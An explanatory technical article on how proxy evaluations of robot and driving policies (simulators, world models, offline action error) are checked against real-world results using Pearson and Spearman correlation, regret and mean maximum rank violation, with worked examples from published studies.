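# How proxy evaluations of robot and driving policies are scored against real results: Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and mean maximum rank violation

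## Proxy evaluators and the data used to check them

Developers of robots and self-driving vehicles often test a control program, or policy, in a physics simulator, inside a neural network that generates video, or against recorded data. Each of these is a proxy evaluator, a cheaper substitute for real-world testing. A proxy is useful to the extent that its results agree with those from real hardware, and researchers usually report that agreement as a single number. Pearson correlation measures how closely proxy and real scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) penalises a proxy for putting policies in the wrong order, and weights each mistake by the real difference in performance. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced MMRV and the SIMPLER simulator in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation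 Policies in Simulation*.

### Policies, rollouts and success rates

The program under test is a policy, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot or vehicle senses into actions. A typical example is RT-1, from Google's robotics researchers (Brohan, Brown et al., 2022). The network receives a written instruction, such as "pick coke can", and an image from the robot's camera. It outputs probabilities for a range of possible actions, and the software draws one for the robot to carry out. An action is a short list of settings: how far to move and turn the gripper, how wide to open it, how to move the wheeled base, and whether to stop. The cycle repeats three times a second, each time with a new image, until the network outputs the stop action or the attempt runs out of time.

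A rollout, often called an episode or trial, is one complete attempt at a task. Brohan and colleagues score a rollout 1 if the robot did what the instruction asked and 0 if it did not. A policy's success rate on a task is the share of its rollouts that score 1.

Testers shift the objects or the robot between rollouts because they want to measure how well the policy performs across a range of starting positions. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the probability that the policy completes the task across those positions. A measured success rate estimates that probability, with some sampling noise. It also depends on the particular robot, task and range of positions, so changing any of them can change the rate even if the policy stays the same.

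Most published comparisons score each rollout only as a success or a failure, which leaves out how well the robot executed the task. *R2S-Eval* (2026) also compares execution quality within pairs of rollouts that have the same score, using a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together).

### Why real testing is slow

In a conventional real test, a person sets out the objects, starts the robot, watches it, records the result and puts everything back. Zhou and colleagues cite the evaluation of OpenVLA, an open-source policy, against its competitors, which took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot set-ups at three institutions and more than 100 hours of labour, or between two and three minutes per rollout. The work grows with every policy, task and repetition. *R2S-Eval* measured operator time for six policies and found that it rose roughly linearly with the number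 of tasks or trials.

Researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 real rollouts, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). Developers also have to choose among many training recipes, data sets and saved versions of a network, and few teams can test every option in the real world. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a review of a robotics competition, describes real rollouts as the evidence that ultimately matters, but as too costly and sparse to guide those choices.

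Automation reduces the human work of real-world testing, but the robot still moves in real time and its hardware wears. Zhou and colleagues built a test station in which one trained network judges success and another drives the arm to put the objects back. It ran about 850 rollouts in 24 hours with three human interventions. Running the same trials by hand would take a person an estimated 16 hours of work. After about eight hours of continuous use, the motors overheated and the measured success rate of an unchanged policy began to drift, so the team now rests the arm for 20 minutes every six hours. The real results used as the standard for checking a proxy can therefore contain measurement error too.

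Some tests are also unsafe to run. When Li and colleagues tested a barely trained version of RT-1 on opening and closing cabinet drawers, the operators stopped after two rollouts because the robot might have damaged itself. The published table lists that policy's success rate on the task as 0.000. Tests involving a sharp knife or broken glass are worse because they can endanger people as well as the robot.

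### Physics simulators, world models and action error

A physics simulator computes what happens next from equations of motion and contact, and draws what the robot's camera would see. Developers of driving systems routinely test in simulators before putting a vehicle on the road. Handling objects is harder to simulate because so much depends on touch. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, reduce contact between surfaces to a few points, simplify friction, and mostly ignore wear and battery voltage. Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. The survey distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how a policy performs in each. A simulator that models friction inaccurately can still give nearly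 the right success rate for a policy that copes with both the simulated and the real friction.

A learned world model is a network that predicts what a robot would see next, given its actions. It learns the regularities of physics from video instead of relying on hand-written equations. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use one as an evaluator. The world model starts from a real photograph of the scene. The policy outputs an action, the world model generates the next images, and the policy uses those images to choose its next action, until the task ends. A full attempt chains together about 20 to 30 generated segments, so a small early error affects everything after it. From more than 324,000 generated segments, Ma, Wang and colleagues concluded that the best evaluators were the models that stayed faithful to the robot's actions over long stretches, which were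 not always the ones with the most realistic images.

A world model outputs a video, and a person or another model has to judge whether the robot in it succeeded. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the Veo video generator and used human raters. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge. A score from a world model can therefore be wrong because the video is wrong or because the judge is. World models sometimes hallucinate success, generating a completed task where the real robot would have failed, and *PlayWorld* (2026) traces large errors in predicted success rates to this.

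The proxy that takes the least work to compute is offline action error, which requires no rollouts. It uses recordings of a person operating the robot. The policy receives the recorded image at each moment, and the error is the squared difference between its action and the person's, averaged over all moments. Li and colleagues computed it on 25 recorded trajectories per data set. Because lower error is better, they flipped its sign before comparing it with success rates.

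A policy's score on recorded human demonstrations is a poor guide to its real performance. Li and colleagues found that it tracked real performance much less well than their simulator did, and Zhou and colleagues found that policies with better scores tended to do worse on the robot. A likely reason is that the images were recorded while a competent human was in control, so a policy's mistake has no effect on what it sees next. On a real robot, a gripper that closes a centimetre too far left changes every image that follows.

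### Paired evaluation

To check a proxy, researchers run the same policies on matching tasks in the proxy and in reality, a procedure called paired evaluation. For N policies, the real tests give success rates R₁ to R_N, and the proxy gives success rates S₁ to S_N in the same order. Plotting one list against the other gives N points, one for each policy.

The Pearson and Spearman correlations, MMRV, regret (how much worse the proxy's choice is than the truly best policy), absolute error and bias are all calculated from these two lists alone. These metrics don't depend on how many rollouts are behind each rate or which rollouts succeeded. If a policy succeeds on 12 of 24 real layouts, and in the simulator succeeds on exactly the other 12, both rates are 0.5 and the agreement looks perfect. Ma and colleagues guard against this by also grading individual rollouts from 0 to 3, where a generated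 rollout earns 2 or 3 only if it ends the same way as its real counterpart.

Studies differ in how closely they match the conditions of real and proxy trials. The Gemini Robotics Team tested eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction and started each generated rollout from the first frame of the robot's four real cameras. *PlayWorld* used 20 real rollouts per policy and 50 in each world model. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* ran each of six policies through the same 90 sessions. Its world model received the opening observation and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not respond to the generated images.

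### SIMPLER and its aim

Most researchers who use robot simulators train a policy in simulation and hope that it will work on a real robot. Li and colleagues did the reverse, testing policies trained on real recordings in simulation, across eight kinds of task and about 1,500 paired rollouts. Because such a policy was not trained in the simulator, it may fail there only because the images look odd or the arm moves differently.

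To correct the arm's movement, the team replayed recorded actions in the simulator, measured how far the simulated arm strayed from the real arm's path, and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until the paths were close. To correct the picture, they placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and transferred colours and surface textures from real images onto the objects and the arm, a step they call Visual Matching. The arm's colour alone can matter a lot. On the coke-can task, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colour but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected colours.

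Two robots appear in the study. The Google Robot has a seven-joint arm with a two-fingered gripper on a wheeled base, and sees through a camera on its head. The WidowX is a small six-joint tabletop arm with a fixed camera looking on. The policies come from three families:

- RT-1 learned from about 130,000 human demonstrations on Google's robots. Three checkpoints (saved versions of the network) took part: one from the very beginning of training, one from 15% of the way through, and one from the end, labelled "Converged".
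- RT-1-X and RT-2-X, which O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) present in *Open X-Embodiment*, learned from data pooled across several kinds of robot arm. RT-1-X has the RT-1 design. RT-2-X starts from a large vision-language model and writes out its actions as if they were text.
- Octo, an open-source policy, learned from 800,000 robot episodes, as Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) report in *Octo*. It comes in a Base and a Small size.

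For "pick coke can", the testers laid the can in three orientations at 25 positions each, which makes 75 real rollouts per policy. The other Google Robot tasks had 60 rollouts (moving one object near another), 54 (opening and closing drawers) and 27 (putting an apple in a drawer). The protocol gives 24 for each of the four WidowX tasks, but the published real rates for putting an eggplant in a basket are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30. The team ran more rollouts in simulation, repeating each Google Robot test with four arm colours and running Octo three times because its output is partly random. For the coke can, that makes 300 simulated rollouts per policy, and 900 for Octo-Base.

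Li and colleagues aim to give practitioners a "readily available signal for policy improvement". If one policy beats another on the real robot, it should also do so in simulation, but they do not expect the simulator to reproduce either policy's real success rate. They also do not mean to replace real tests, since a simulator will always be an imperfect proxy.

### Six policies and a coke can

These are the published success rates for "pick coke can" under Visual Matching, averaged over the three orientations. Multiplying each real rate by 75 gives the number of successful rollouts.

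| Policy | Real successes (of 75) | Real success rate (R) | Simulated success rate (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 69 | 0.920 | 0.710 |
| RT-2-X | 68 | 0.907 | 0.787 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 64 | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| RT-1-X | 57 | 0.760 | 0.567 |
| Octo-Base | 22 | 0.293 | 0.170 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 10 | 0.133 | 0.027 |

The same four policies are good at the task, and the same two are bad at it, in simulation and in the real tests. Simulation reverses the real order of the top three, although the best two policies in the real tests are only one can apart. The simulated rate is lower than the real rate for every policy except RT-1 (Converged), where the two rates are nearly equal.

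### Four questions to ask of a proxy

Ranking the policies by simulated score alone puts most pairs in the table in the right order, but it also puts RT-1 (Converged) first, although it came third in the real tests.

A proxy evaluation should also measure how much better one policy is than another, because a small improvement may not justify a costly change. RT-2-X beats RT-1-X by about 15 percentage points on the real robot and by 22 in the simulator.

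The simulator underestimates how well RT-1-X picks up the can. The policy drops or misses it in about one in four real trials and more than four in ten simulated ones.

The table does not show how a policy fails, and neither does any number that depends only on R and S. For example, a missed grasp and a knife swung towards somebody's hand both score 0. To see how a policy fails, we have to look at the rollouts. When the Gemini Robotics Team watched generated videos of one policy, they found that many of its failures with unfamiliar objects happened because the robot reached for a familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which it knew from training. *PlayWorld* compares how often each type of failure occurs in the world model and on the robot.

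Researchers disagree about what a proxy has to get right. Li and colleagues want it to preserve comparisons between policies and accept that its success rates may be wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap for a single policy as the absolute difference between its simulated and real performance, so a simulator that ranks six policies perfectly can still have a large gap on each. Ma and colleagues want a world model to preserve the "ranking, success prediction, and risk profile" of real policies, though the central measure in their study is a correlation. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the result will be used. A researcher choosing the best of six checkpoints can still choose correctly if all six score 15 points too low in simulation. Someone deciding whether to let that checkpoint run in a kitchen with people in it needs an accurate success rate,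 and probably needs to know what the robot does when it fails.

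## Pearson correlation and the view that proxy scores should rise with real ones

When a change to a policy raises its simulated success rate by ten points, the developer wants to know whether the real rate will rise too, and ideally by how much. A proxy can help with this even if its success rates are wrong, as long as its scores rise and fall with the real ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of scores do this. When Li and colleagues applied it to robot arms, they cited a study of robots that navigate rooms as precedent.

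### Judging a simulator by what it predicts

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts real performance, not by how realistic its images and physics are. The paper's reason is that people use simulators to choose between methods. If gains in simulation don't predict gains on the robot, every change still needs a physical test and the simulator saves no work.

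In 2019 a competition ranked navigation programs entirely inside Habitat, a photorealistic simulator of indoor spaces. Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether the programs that ranked highest there would also do best on a real robot.

The researchers set up a lab room of 6.5 by 10 metres in three layouts, each with more cardboard obstacles than the last, and scanned every layout with a 3D camera to make a virtual copy. They then trained nine navigation models in simulation. The models differed in what they saw (colour images, depth readings, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the simulator settings used for training. Each model drove five routes per layout, three times each, on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot and again in the virtual copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

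A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. The team also computed success weighted by path length (SPL), in which a failure scores 0 and a success scores more the closer its route was to the shortest possible one.

With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation for SPL was higher, at 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models were in the wrong order.

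### Sliding along walls

Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. A virtual robot that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping, as happens in several other simulators. Habitat also measured the distance covered in each step as a straight line between the start and end points, so a model could slide around an obstacle and be scored as if it had taken a shorter path through it. The models learned to exploit this during training. Sliding doesn't work on the real robot, because its bump sensors force it to stop on contact.

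Kadian and colleagues held the nine models and the real results fixed and varied the simulator's settings to find the combination with the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had sliding off and no movement error. The competition's settings also had no movement error, so the improvement below comes entirely from turning sliding off.

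| Habitat setting | Correlation, success rate | Correlation, SPL | Pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on (2019 competition) | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 |

This is good evidence for judging simulators by how well they predict real results. Habitat's images looked realistic under both settings, so nobody could have told from them that one setting was nearly useless for comparing success rates. The paired tests revealed this and gave the team a number to improve.

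The 0.844 is probably slightly too high, because the team calculated it on the same nine models and real runs that it had used to choose the setting. But there was also an independent reason to turn sliding off.

Realism still matters. When the team deleted 5% of the triangles that make up the virtual room, the correlation fell by 23%. But adding realism did not always help. Real wheels do not move a robot exactly the distance commanded, yet simulating this error made the predictions worse. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error matched the real robot poorly.

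Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, found a similar effect in robot arms and hands. They compared five pre-trained vision networks, which turn camera images into a form that a policy can learn from. The correlation between real scores and scores on a general-purpose simulation benchmark was −0.475. It was 0.895 in simulations built to resemble the real set-ups, with the same number of demonstrations and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint.

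Each point behind the 0.895 correlation is one network on one task, so part of the correlation arises because some tasks are easier both in simulation and on the real robot. Within single tasks, the published success rates give correlations between 0.66 and 0.79. The simulated and real scores also came from different policies, trained on simulated and real demonstrations respectively. When Silwal and colleagues moved the simulation-trained policies onto the real arm for a reaching task, all five fell from at least 80% success to zero. The 0.895 therefore supports using simulation to choose a vision network, which is a narrower claim than being able to predict how a given policy will do.

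Both papers call their measure SRCC. Kadian and colleagues introduced the abbreviation for "Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient" and defined it as Pearson's r. Elsewhere SRCC usually stands for Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, so it is worth checking which one a robotics paper means.

### The formula, worked on the coke can

Let R̄ and S̄ be the averages of the real rates Rᵢ and the proxy rates Sᵢ over all N policies. Then

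r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[ Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

where each sum runs over the N policies. The numerator takes each policy's distance from the real average and multiplies it by the distance from the proxy average. The product is positive when a policy is above average on both lists or below average on both, and negative when it is above on one and below on the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

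For the six coke-can policies, the real average is 0.644 and the simulated average is 0.520.

| Policy | R − R̄ | S − S̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.276 | 0.190 | 0.052 |
| RT-2-X | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.209 | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| RT-1-X | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Octo-Base | −0.351 | −0.350 | 0.123 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | −0.511 | −0.493 | 0.252 |

The products add up to 0.573. The squared distances add up to 0.587 for the real rates and 0.589 for the simulated ones, and the square root of 0.587 × 0.589 is 0.588. Dividing 0.573 by 0.588 gives r ≈ 0.975. Li and colleagues published 0.976, and the difference comes from rounding in the table.

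The simulation ranks the top three policies in the wrong order, but this hardly affects r because all three are well above average on both lists, so their products are positive. The two weakest policies supply about two thirds of the numerator, a sign of how much r depends on the range of policies tested.

The square of r, here about 95%, is the share of the variation in real rates that a straight line accounts for. The best line for predicting the real rate R from the simulated rate S is R ≈ 0.14 + 0.97 × S. It predicts the real rates of RT-2-X and Octo-Base to within about one percentage point. For RT-1 (Converged) it predicts 97%, but the real rate was 85%, an error of 12 percentage points despite the correlation of 0.975.

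### Shifting and rescaling the proxy

The correlation stays the same if we add a constant to every proxy score or multiply every proxy score by a positive number. The proof takes a few lines. Replace each Sᵢ with a + bSᵢ, where b is positive. The new average is a + bS̄, so the new distance from the average is

(a + bSᵢ) − (a + bS̄) = b(Sᵢ − S̄)

The constant a drops out. Every product in the numerator carries a factor of b. In the denominator, the sum of squared proxy distances carries a factor of b², which becomes b after taking the square root. The two factors of b cancel, so r is unchanged.

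Pearson's r equals 1 whenever the points lie on a straight line that slopes upwards, but the proxy and real rates are equal only if that line is the diagonal.

Li and colleagues' results contain a good example. They repeated the coke-can test in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, to check that their findings did not depend on one physics engine. This run left out RT-2-X and varied the backgrounds, lighting and table surfaces instead of matching the simulated scene to photographs of the real one.

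| Policy | Real success rate | Isaac Sim success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.920 | 0.441 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.853 | 0.410 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.380 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.015 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 0.133 | 0.044 |
| Average | 0.592 | 0.258 |

The published correlation is 0.973, almost the same as the 0.976 from the original simulator. But the five policies succeeded 59% of the time on the real robot and 26% in Isaac Sim, a gap of 33 points, compared with 13 points in the original simulator. RT-1 (15%), the best policy in reality, picked up the can in more than nine of ten real attempts but failed in more than half of the simulated ones. These gaps don't contradict Li and colleagues, who wanted only the comparisons between policies to carry over from simulation to reality.

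A developer can't tell from Pearson correlation alone how large a real gain to expect from a gain in simulation. On the best-fitting lines for these five policies, a gain of one simulated point corresponds to about 0.97 real points in the original simulator and about 1.65 in Isaac Sim. The correlation is nearly the same for both simulators because rescaling the scores doesn't change it. A high r means that a straight line fits the tested policies well. The real gain per simulated point is the slope of that line, which few papers report.

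Kadian and colleagues' simulator came close to real scores once they turned sliding off. The average gap between simulated and real SPL, calculated from their table, fell from 0.14 to 0.05. They concluded that they could predict fairly accurately how a model would do on the robot, and they rightly based this on the points lying near the diagonal. The rise in correlation alone would not have supported that conclusion, since r could have reached 0.875 even if every simulated score had been far too low.

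### A perfect ranking with a lower r

A proxy can also put every policy in the right order and still get a mediocre correlation. Take four invented policies and two proxies.

| | Real success rate | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Policy 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Policy 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Pearson correlation with real rates | | 0.83 | 1.00 |

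Proxy A might be a simulator whose gripper is so slippery that only the best policy can hold objects. Plotted against the real scores, its scores follow a steep curve instead of a line. The products of the paired distances from the means add up to 0.24, and the squared distances add up to 0.20 and 0.4216, so r is 0.24 / √(0.20 × 0.4216), or about 0.83. Proxy B underestimates the best policy by 55 points, but its scores lie exactly on a line, so its correlation is perfect.

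Both proxies would lead a developer to the right policy, so A's lower score doesn't matter to someone who only needs to pick the best one. It does matter to someone trying to improve policy 1, who could double its real success rate, see almost no change in proxy A, and might then drop a change that worked. This is a fair reason to measure linearity as well as rank order.

Kadian and colleagues ask how likely it is that method A will beat method B in reality if it does so in simulation. That question is about order, so the count of reversed pairs answers it more directly than r, the measure they chose. They note that researchers could use a rank correlation instead. Li and colleagues proposed MMRV, partly because r penalises curved relationships like the one in proxy A.

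### "Score-level" agreement

Some recent papers describe Pearson correlation in words that suggest it measures more than it does. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a video of a real scene into a working simulation. It compares simulated and real results on seven tasks, with three to five policies per task and 25 rollouts for each policy. It reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and says that this measure "captures score-level agreement", while MMRV checks the ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares three simulators, uses the phrase "score-level linear agreement". (A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes in images and instructions and outputs robot actions.) It adds that Spearman correlation is useful even when simulated success rates do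 not perfectly match the real ones.

A high r does not show that the simulated success rates are about right. As proved above, r stays the same when a constant is added to every proxy score or every score is multiplied by a positive constant, so it cannot detect a proxy whose scores are all 30 points too low or all half what they should be. The term "score-level" is accurate in that the formula uses the scores themselves and not their ranks, and the word "linear" in the second paper helps too. But a reader who learns that one metric checks the ranking and the other checks the scores will probably conclude that a high r means the success rates are about right.

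Ranawaka and colleagues' results show that correlation can be a poor guide to how closely simulated success rates match real ones. For each task, the table lists their published correlation and the average absolute gap between simulated and real success rates, calculated here from their published rates.

| Task | Policies | Pearson correlation | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
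| Marker in Cup | 5 | 0.995 | 2 |
| Serve Fruits | 5 | 0.960 | 8 |
| Store Marker | 3 | 0.915 | 39 |
| Throw Away Trash | 3 | 0.910 | 21 |
| Cup in Bowl | 5 | 0.907 | 15 |
| Stack Dishware | 3 | 0.883 | 47 |
| Clear Table | 5 | 0.810 | 10 |

The simulation reproduces the real success rates on Marker in Cup. On Store Marker, where the robot puts a marker in a drawer and closes it, the three policies succeeded 48%, 60% and 32% of the time on the real robot but 4%, 20% and 0% of the time in simulation. The correlation is still 0.915, and MMRV is 0, its best possible value. Clear Table has the lowest correlation of the seven tasks, although its simulated rates are closer to the real ones than those of four tasks with higher correlations.

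The gaps are largest on the three tasks that Ranawaka and colleagues chose as more challenging for the policies, which they first trained further on 50 real demonstrations per task. They point out that a few difficult steps in a long task can keep the success rate low for the whole task. They therefore tried starting the simulated attempts partway through, for example with the drawer already open, and compared the results with real success rates for the whole task. The average correlation on the three tasks rose from 0.902 to 0.951.

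Shortening the simulated task is sensible if the aim is for simulated and real scores to rise together, because the easier test separates the policies better. But the simulated success rates can no longer be checked against the real ones, since the two now refer to different tasks. On Store Marker, the new simulated rates of 52%, 76% and 36% are quite near the real ones because the simulation is too hard and the shortened task is easier, and these two errors happen to offset each other.

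Pearson's r is also undefined when a proxy gives every policy the same score. Ranawaka and colleagues compared their system with PolaRiS, an earlier tool for building simulations from scans of real scenes. On Throw Away Trash, all three policies scored 0% in PolaRiS. Every distance from the proxy average is then zero, so r becomes zero divided by zero. The published table has a dash in place of a value.

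Ranawaka and colleagues report that their average correlation is more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS. The published figures give that difference only if the PolaRiS average excludes the task whose correlation is undefined. PolaRiS is therefore not penalized for failing to distinguish the three policies on that task. They also ran PolaRiS without the brief extra training on simulated data that its developers recommend, so the comparison may understate how well it performs when used as intended.

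## Spearman correlation, regret and the view that order is enough

A developer with six checkpoints and one robot uses simulated scores only to choose which checkpoint to install. The choice will be correct as long as the policy that does best on the robot also scores highest in simulation. On this view, any distortion that keeps the scores in the right order is harmless, including nonlinear ones that lower Pearson correlation.

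The argument that order is enough is even stronger when a developer uses the proxy only to choose which policies to test on the real robot. The developer can then run the top two or three, and those rollouts measure the success rates that the simulator estimated incorrectly.

### Choosing policies from logged data

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning had worked out this position by 2020. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes. In the offline version, the policy learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour, because letting a half-trained policy control a robot or make decisions in a hospital can be expensive or dangerous. For the same reason, researchers also want to judge the finished policy from the log. They estimate its value, the average total reward it would collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward is 1 for completing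 the task, and later rewards count in full, the value is the success rate.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separated two uses of such estimates. In evaluation, the aim is an accurate value for each policy, so that on a plot of estimated against actual values every point lies near the diagonal. In selection, the aim is to pick the best policy from a set, or one nearly as good, and this can succeed with points far from the diagonal. The team trained 256 policies per task with different settings, computed a score for each from the log, and imagined a developer running the top k policies for real. They used three measures:

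- Absolute error is the size of the difference between a policy's estimated and actual value. An error of zero for every policy guarantees a perfect ranking, but a large error doesn't rule one out.
- Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.
- Regret@k is the actual value of the best policy in the whole set minus the actual value of the best policy among the proxy's top k.

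Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built the same three measures into a public benchmark with 10 to 96 policies per task. They chose these measures because many earlier papers reported only the error of the estimates, while people mostly used the methods to find the best policy in a pool. The best method depended on the measure. On one of the benchmark's two groups of tasks, a version of fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to predict a policy's future reward, had the lowest absolute error and regret@1. But importance sampling, which reweights the logged rewards to suit the new policy, had a better rank correlation.

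One of the methods in the benchmark is a forerunner of today's world models. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) describes networks that learn from logged data how a simulated body responds to actions. Researchers can then run a new policy inside the network. This method had the highest median ρ over nine tasks in Fu and colleagues' results, 0.90, but its ρ was −0.33 on a task where an arm inserts a ball. Where it did badly, it gave nearly the same value to every policy.

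Both studies took their actual values from simulators because, as Paine and colleagues explain, measuring hundreds of policies on physical robots is hard. The studies are good evidence that selection and evaluation are different problems, but they don't show how well one can rank policies for a real robot from a log.

### Computing ρ

Give the policy with the highest real success rate rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, and do the same for the proxy scores. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the real and proxy ranks of policy i, and ā and b̄ are the average ranks, then

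ρ = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Without ties, each list contains the numbers 1 to N once, so both sums under the root equal N(N² − 1)/12. The formula then reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

where dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. For the coke-can policies:

| Policy | Real rank | Simulated rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| RT-2-X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
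| RT-1-X | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35) = 0.77. Pearson's r on the same results was 0.976. Neighbouring policies are always one rank apart, however close their scores are, so the single can that separates RT-1 (15%) from RT-2-X counts for as much as the 47 points between RT-1-X and Octo-Base.

Policies with the same score each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and ρ is then calculated with the full formula. Ties are common in robot tests because several weak policies may fail every time. If Octo-Base and RT-1 (Begin) had both scored zero in simulation, each would have had rank 5.5. The full formula would then give 0.754 and the short one 0.757. The short formula's error grows with the number of ties. If every policy ties, ρ is undefined, as is r.

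Fu and colleagues describe the ranking step in words but leave it out of their formula, so anyone who programs the formula as printed will get Pearson's r. *HOPE* (2023), which evaluates policies for e-learning and healthcare, includes the ranks in its formula.

Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is the share of pairs of policies that the proxy orders correctly minus the share it reverses. The simulator orders 12 of the 15 coke-can pairs correctly and reverses 3, so τ = 0.6.

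Any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves ρ unchanged. Pearson's r is guaranteed to stay the same only under shifts and positive rescaling, so ρ carries even less information about success rates. If three policies succeed 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on the robot and score 0.1%, 0.2% and 5% in a simulator, the simulator's ρ is 1.

### Computing regret

RT-1 (Converged) has the highest simulated score on the coke can task. Its real success rate is 0.853 and the best real rate is 0.920, so regret@1 is 0.067. A developer who installed it would see about five more failures in 75 attempts than with the best policy. Testing the top two simulated policies on the robot would add RT-2-X, which has a real success rate of 0.907, so regret@2 is 0.013, or one more failure in 75. That would take 150 real rollouts, compared with 450 for all six policies.

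Some papers normalise regret so that they can average it over tasks, but they divide by different quantities. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), which drops absolute error and reports only ρ and regret@3, divides by the gap between the best and worst policies. This turns the coke can regret of 0.067 into 0.085. Paine and colleagues divide by the value of the best policy, which gives 0.072.

Regret depends on real performance, so unlike ρ it reflects how much performance is lost by choosing the wrong policy. But it is measured against the best policy in the set. If the best of six checkpoints drops four cans in five, a proxy that picks it still has zero regret. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that relative values are enough for picking a policy, but that deploying one may still require an absolute measure to assess the cost and danger.

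### When ρ and regret disagree

Li and colleagues' two simulators provide a neat example. Five of the coke-can policies ran in both the original simulator and Isaac Sim.

| Policy | Real rank | Original simulator | Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| RT-1-X | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Octo-Base | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| ρ | | 0.90 | 0.90 |
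| Regret@1 | | 0.067 | 0 |

Each simulator puts one pair of neighbouring policies in the wrong order, so ρ is the same for both. In Isaac Sim the pair is at the bottom of the list, so the error doesn't affect which policy comes first. A developer picking a single policy would have done better with Isaac Sim, even though its success rates were much further from the real ones. This is what the order-is-enough view predicts. More ranking errors at the bottom would lower ρ a lot without changing regret. With six policies, reversing the bottom four lowers ρ to 0.43 but leaves regret@1 and regret@2 at zero.

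A proxy can also have a high ρ and a large regret. Suppose the best of ten policies succeeds 90% of the time and the second best 50%, and a proxy swaps these two but ranks the other eight correctly. Then ρ is 0.988 and regret@1 is 40 percentage points.

Rank correlation and regret also disagree in published results. On a task in which a simulated fish swims to a target, Fu and colleagues found nearly equal rank correlations for two methods, 0.56 for the variational power method and 0.59 for a version of fitted Q-evaluation. The normalised regret@5 was 0.02 for the first and 0.49 for the second. If a developer had tried the top five policies from each method's ranking, the best of the first five would have been almost as good as the best policy overall, while the best of the second five would have been about halfway between the best policy and the worst.

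Spearman's ρ alone doesn't show whether the mistakes are near the top or the bottom of the ranking, or whether the reversed policies differ by one can or by fifty. Mean maximum rank violation accounts for the size of that difference but not for where the mistake falls in the ranking.

### The distortion must be the same for every policy

An increasing distortion of the real scores preserves the ranking only if the same curve applies to every policy. In practice, proxies often favour some kinds of policy over others and so rank them in the wrong order.

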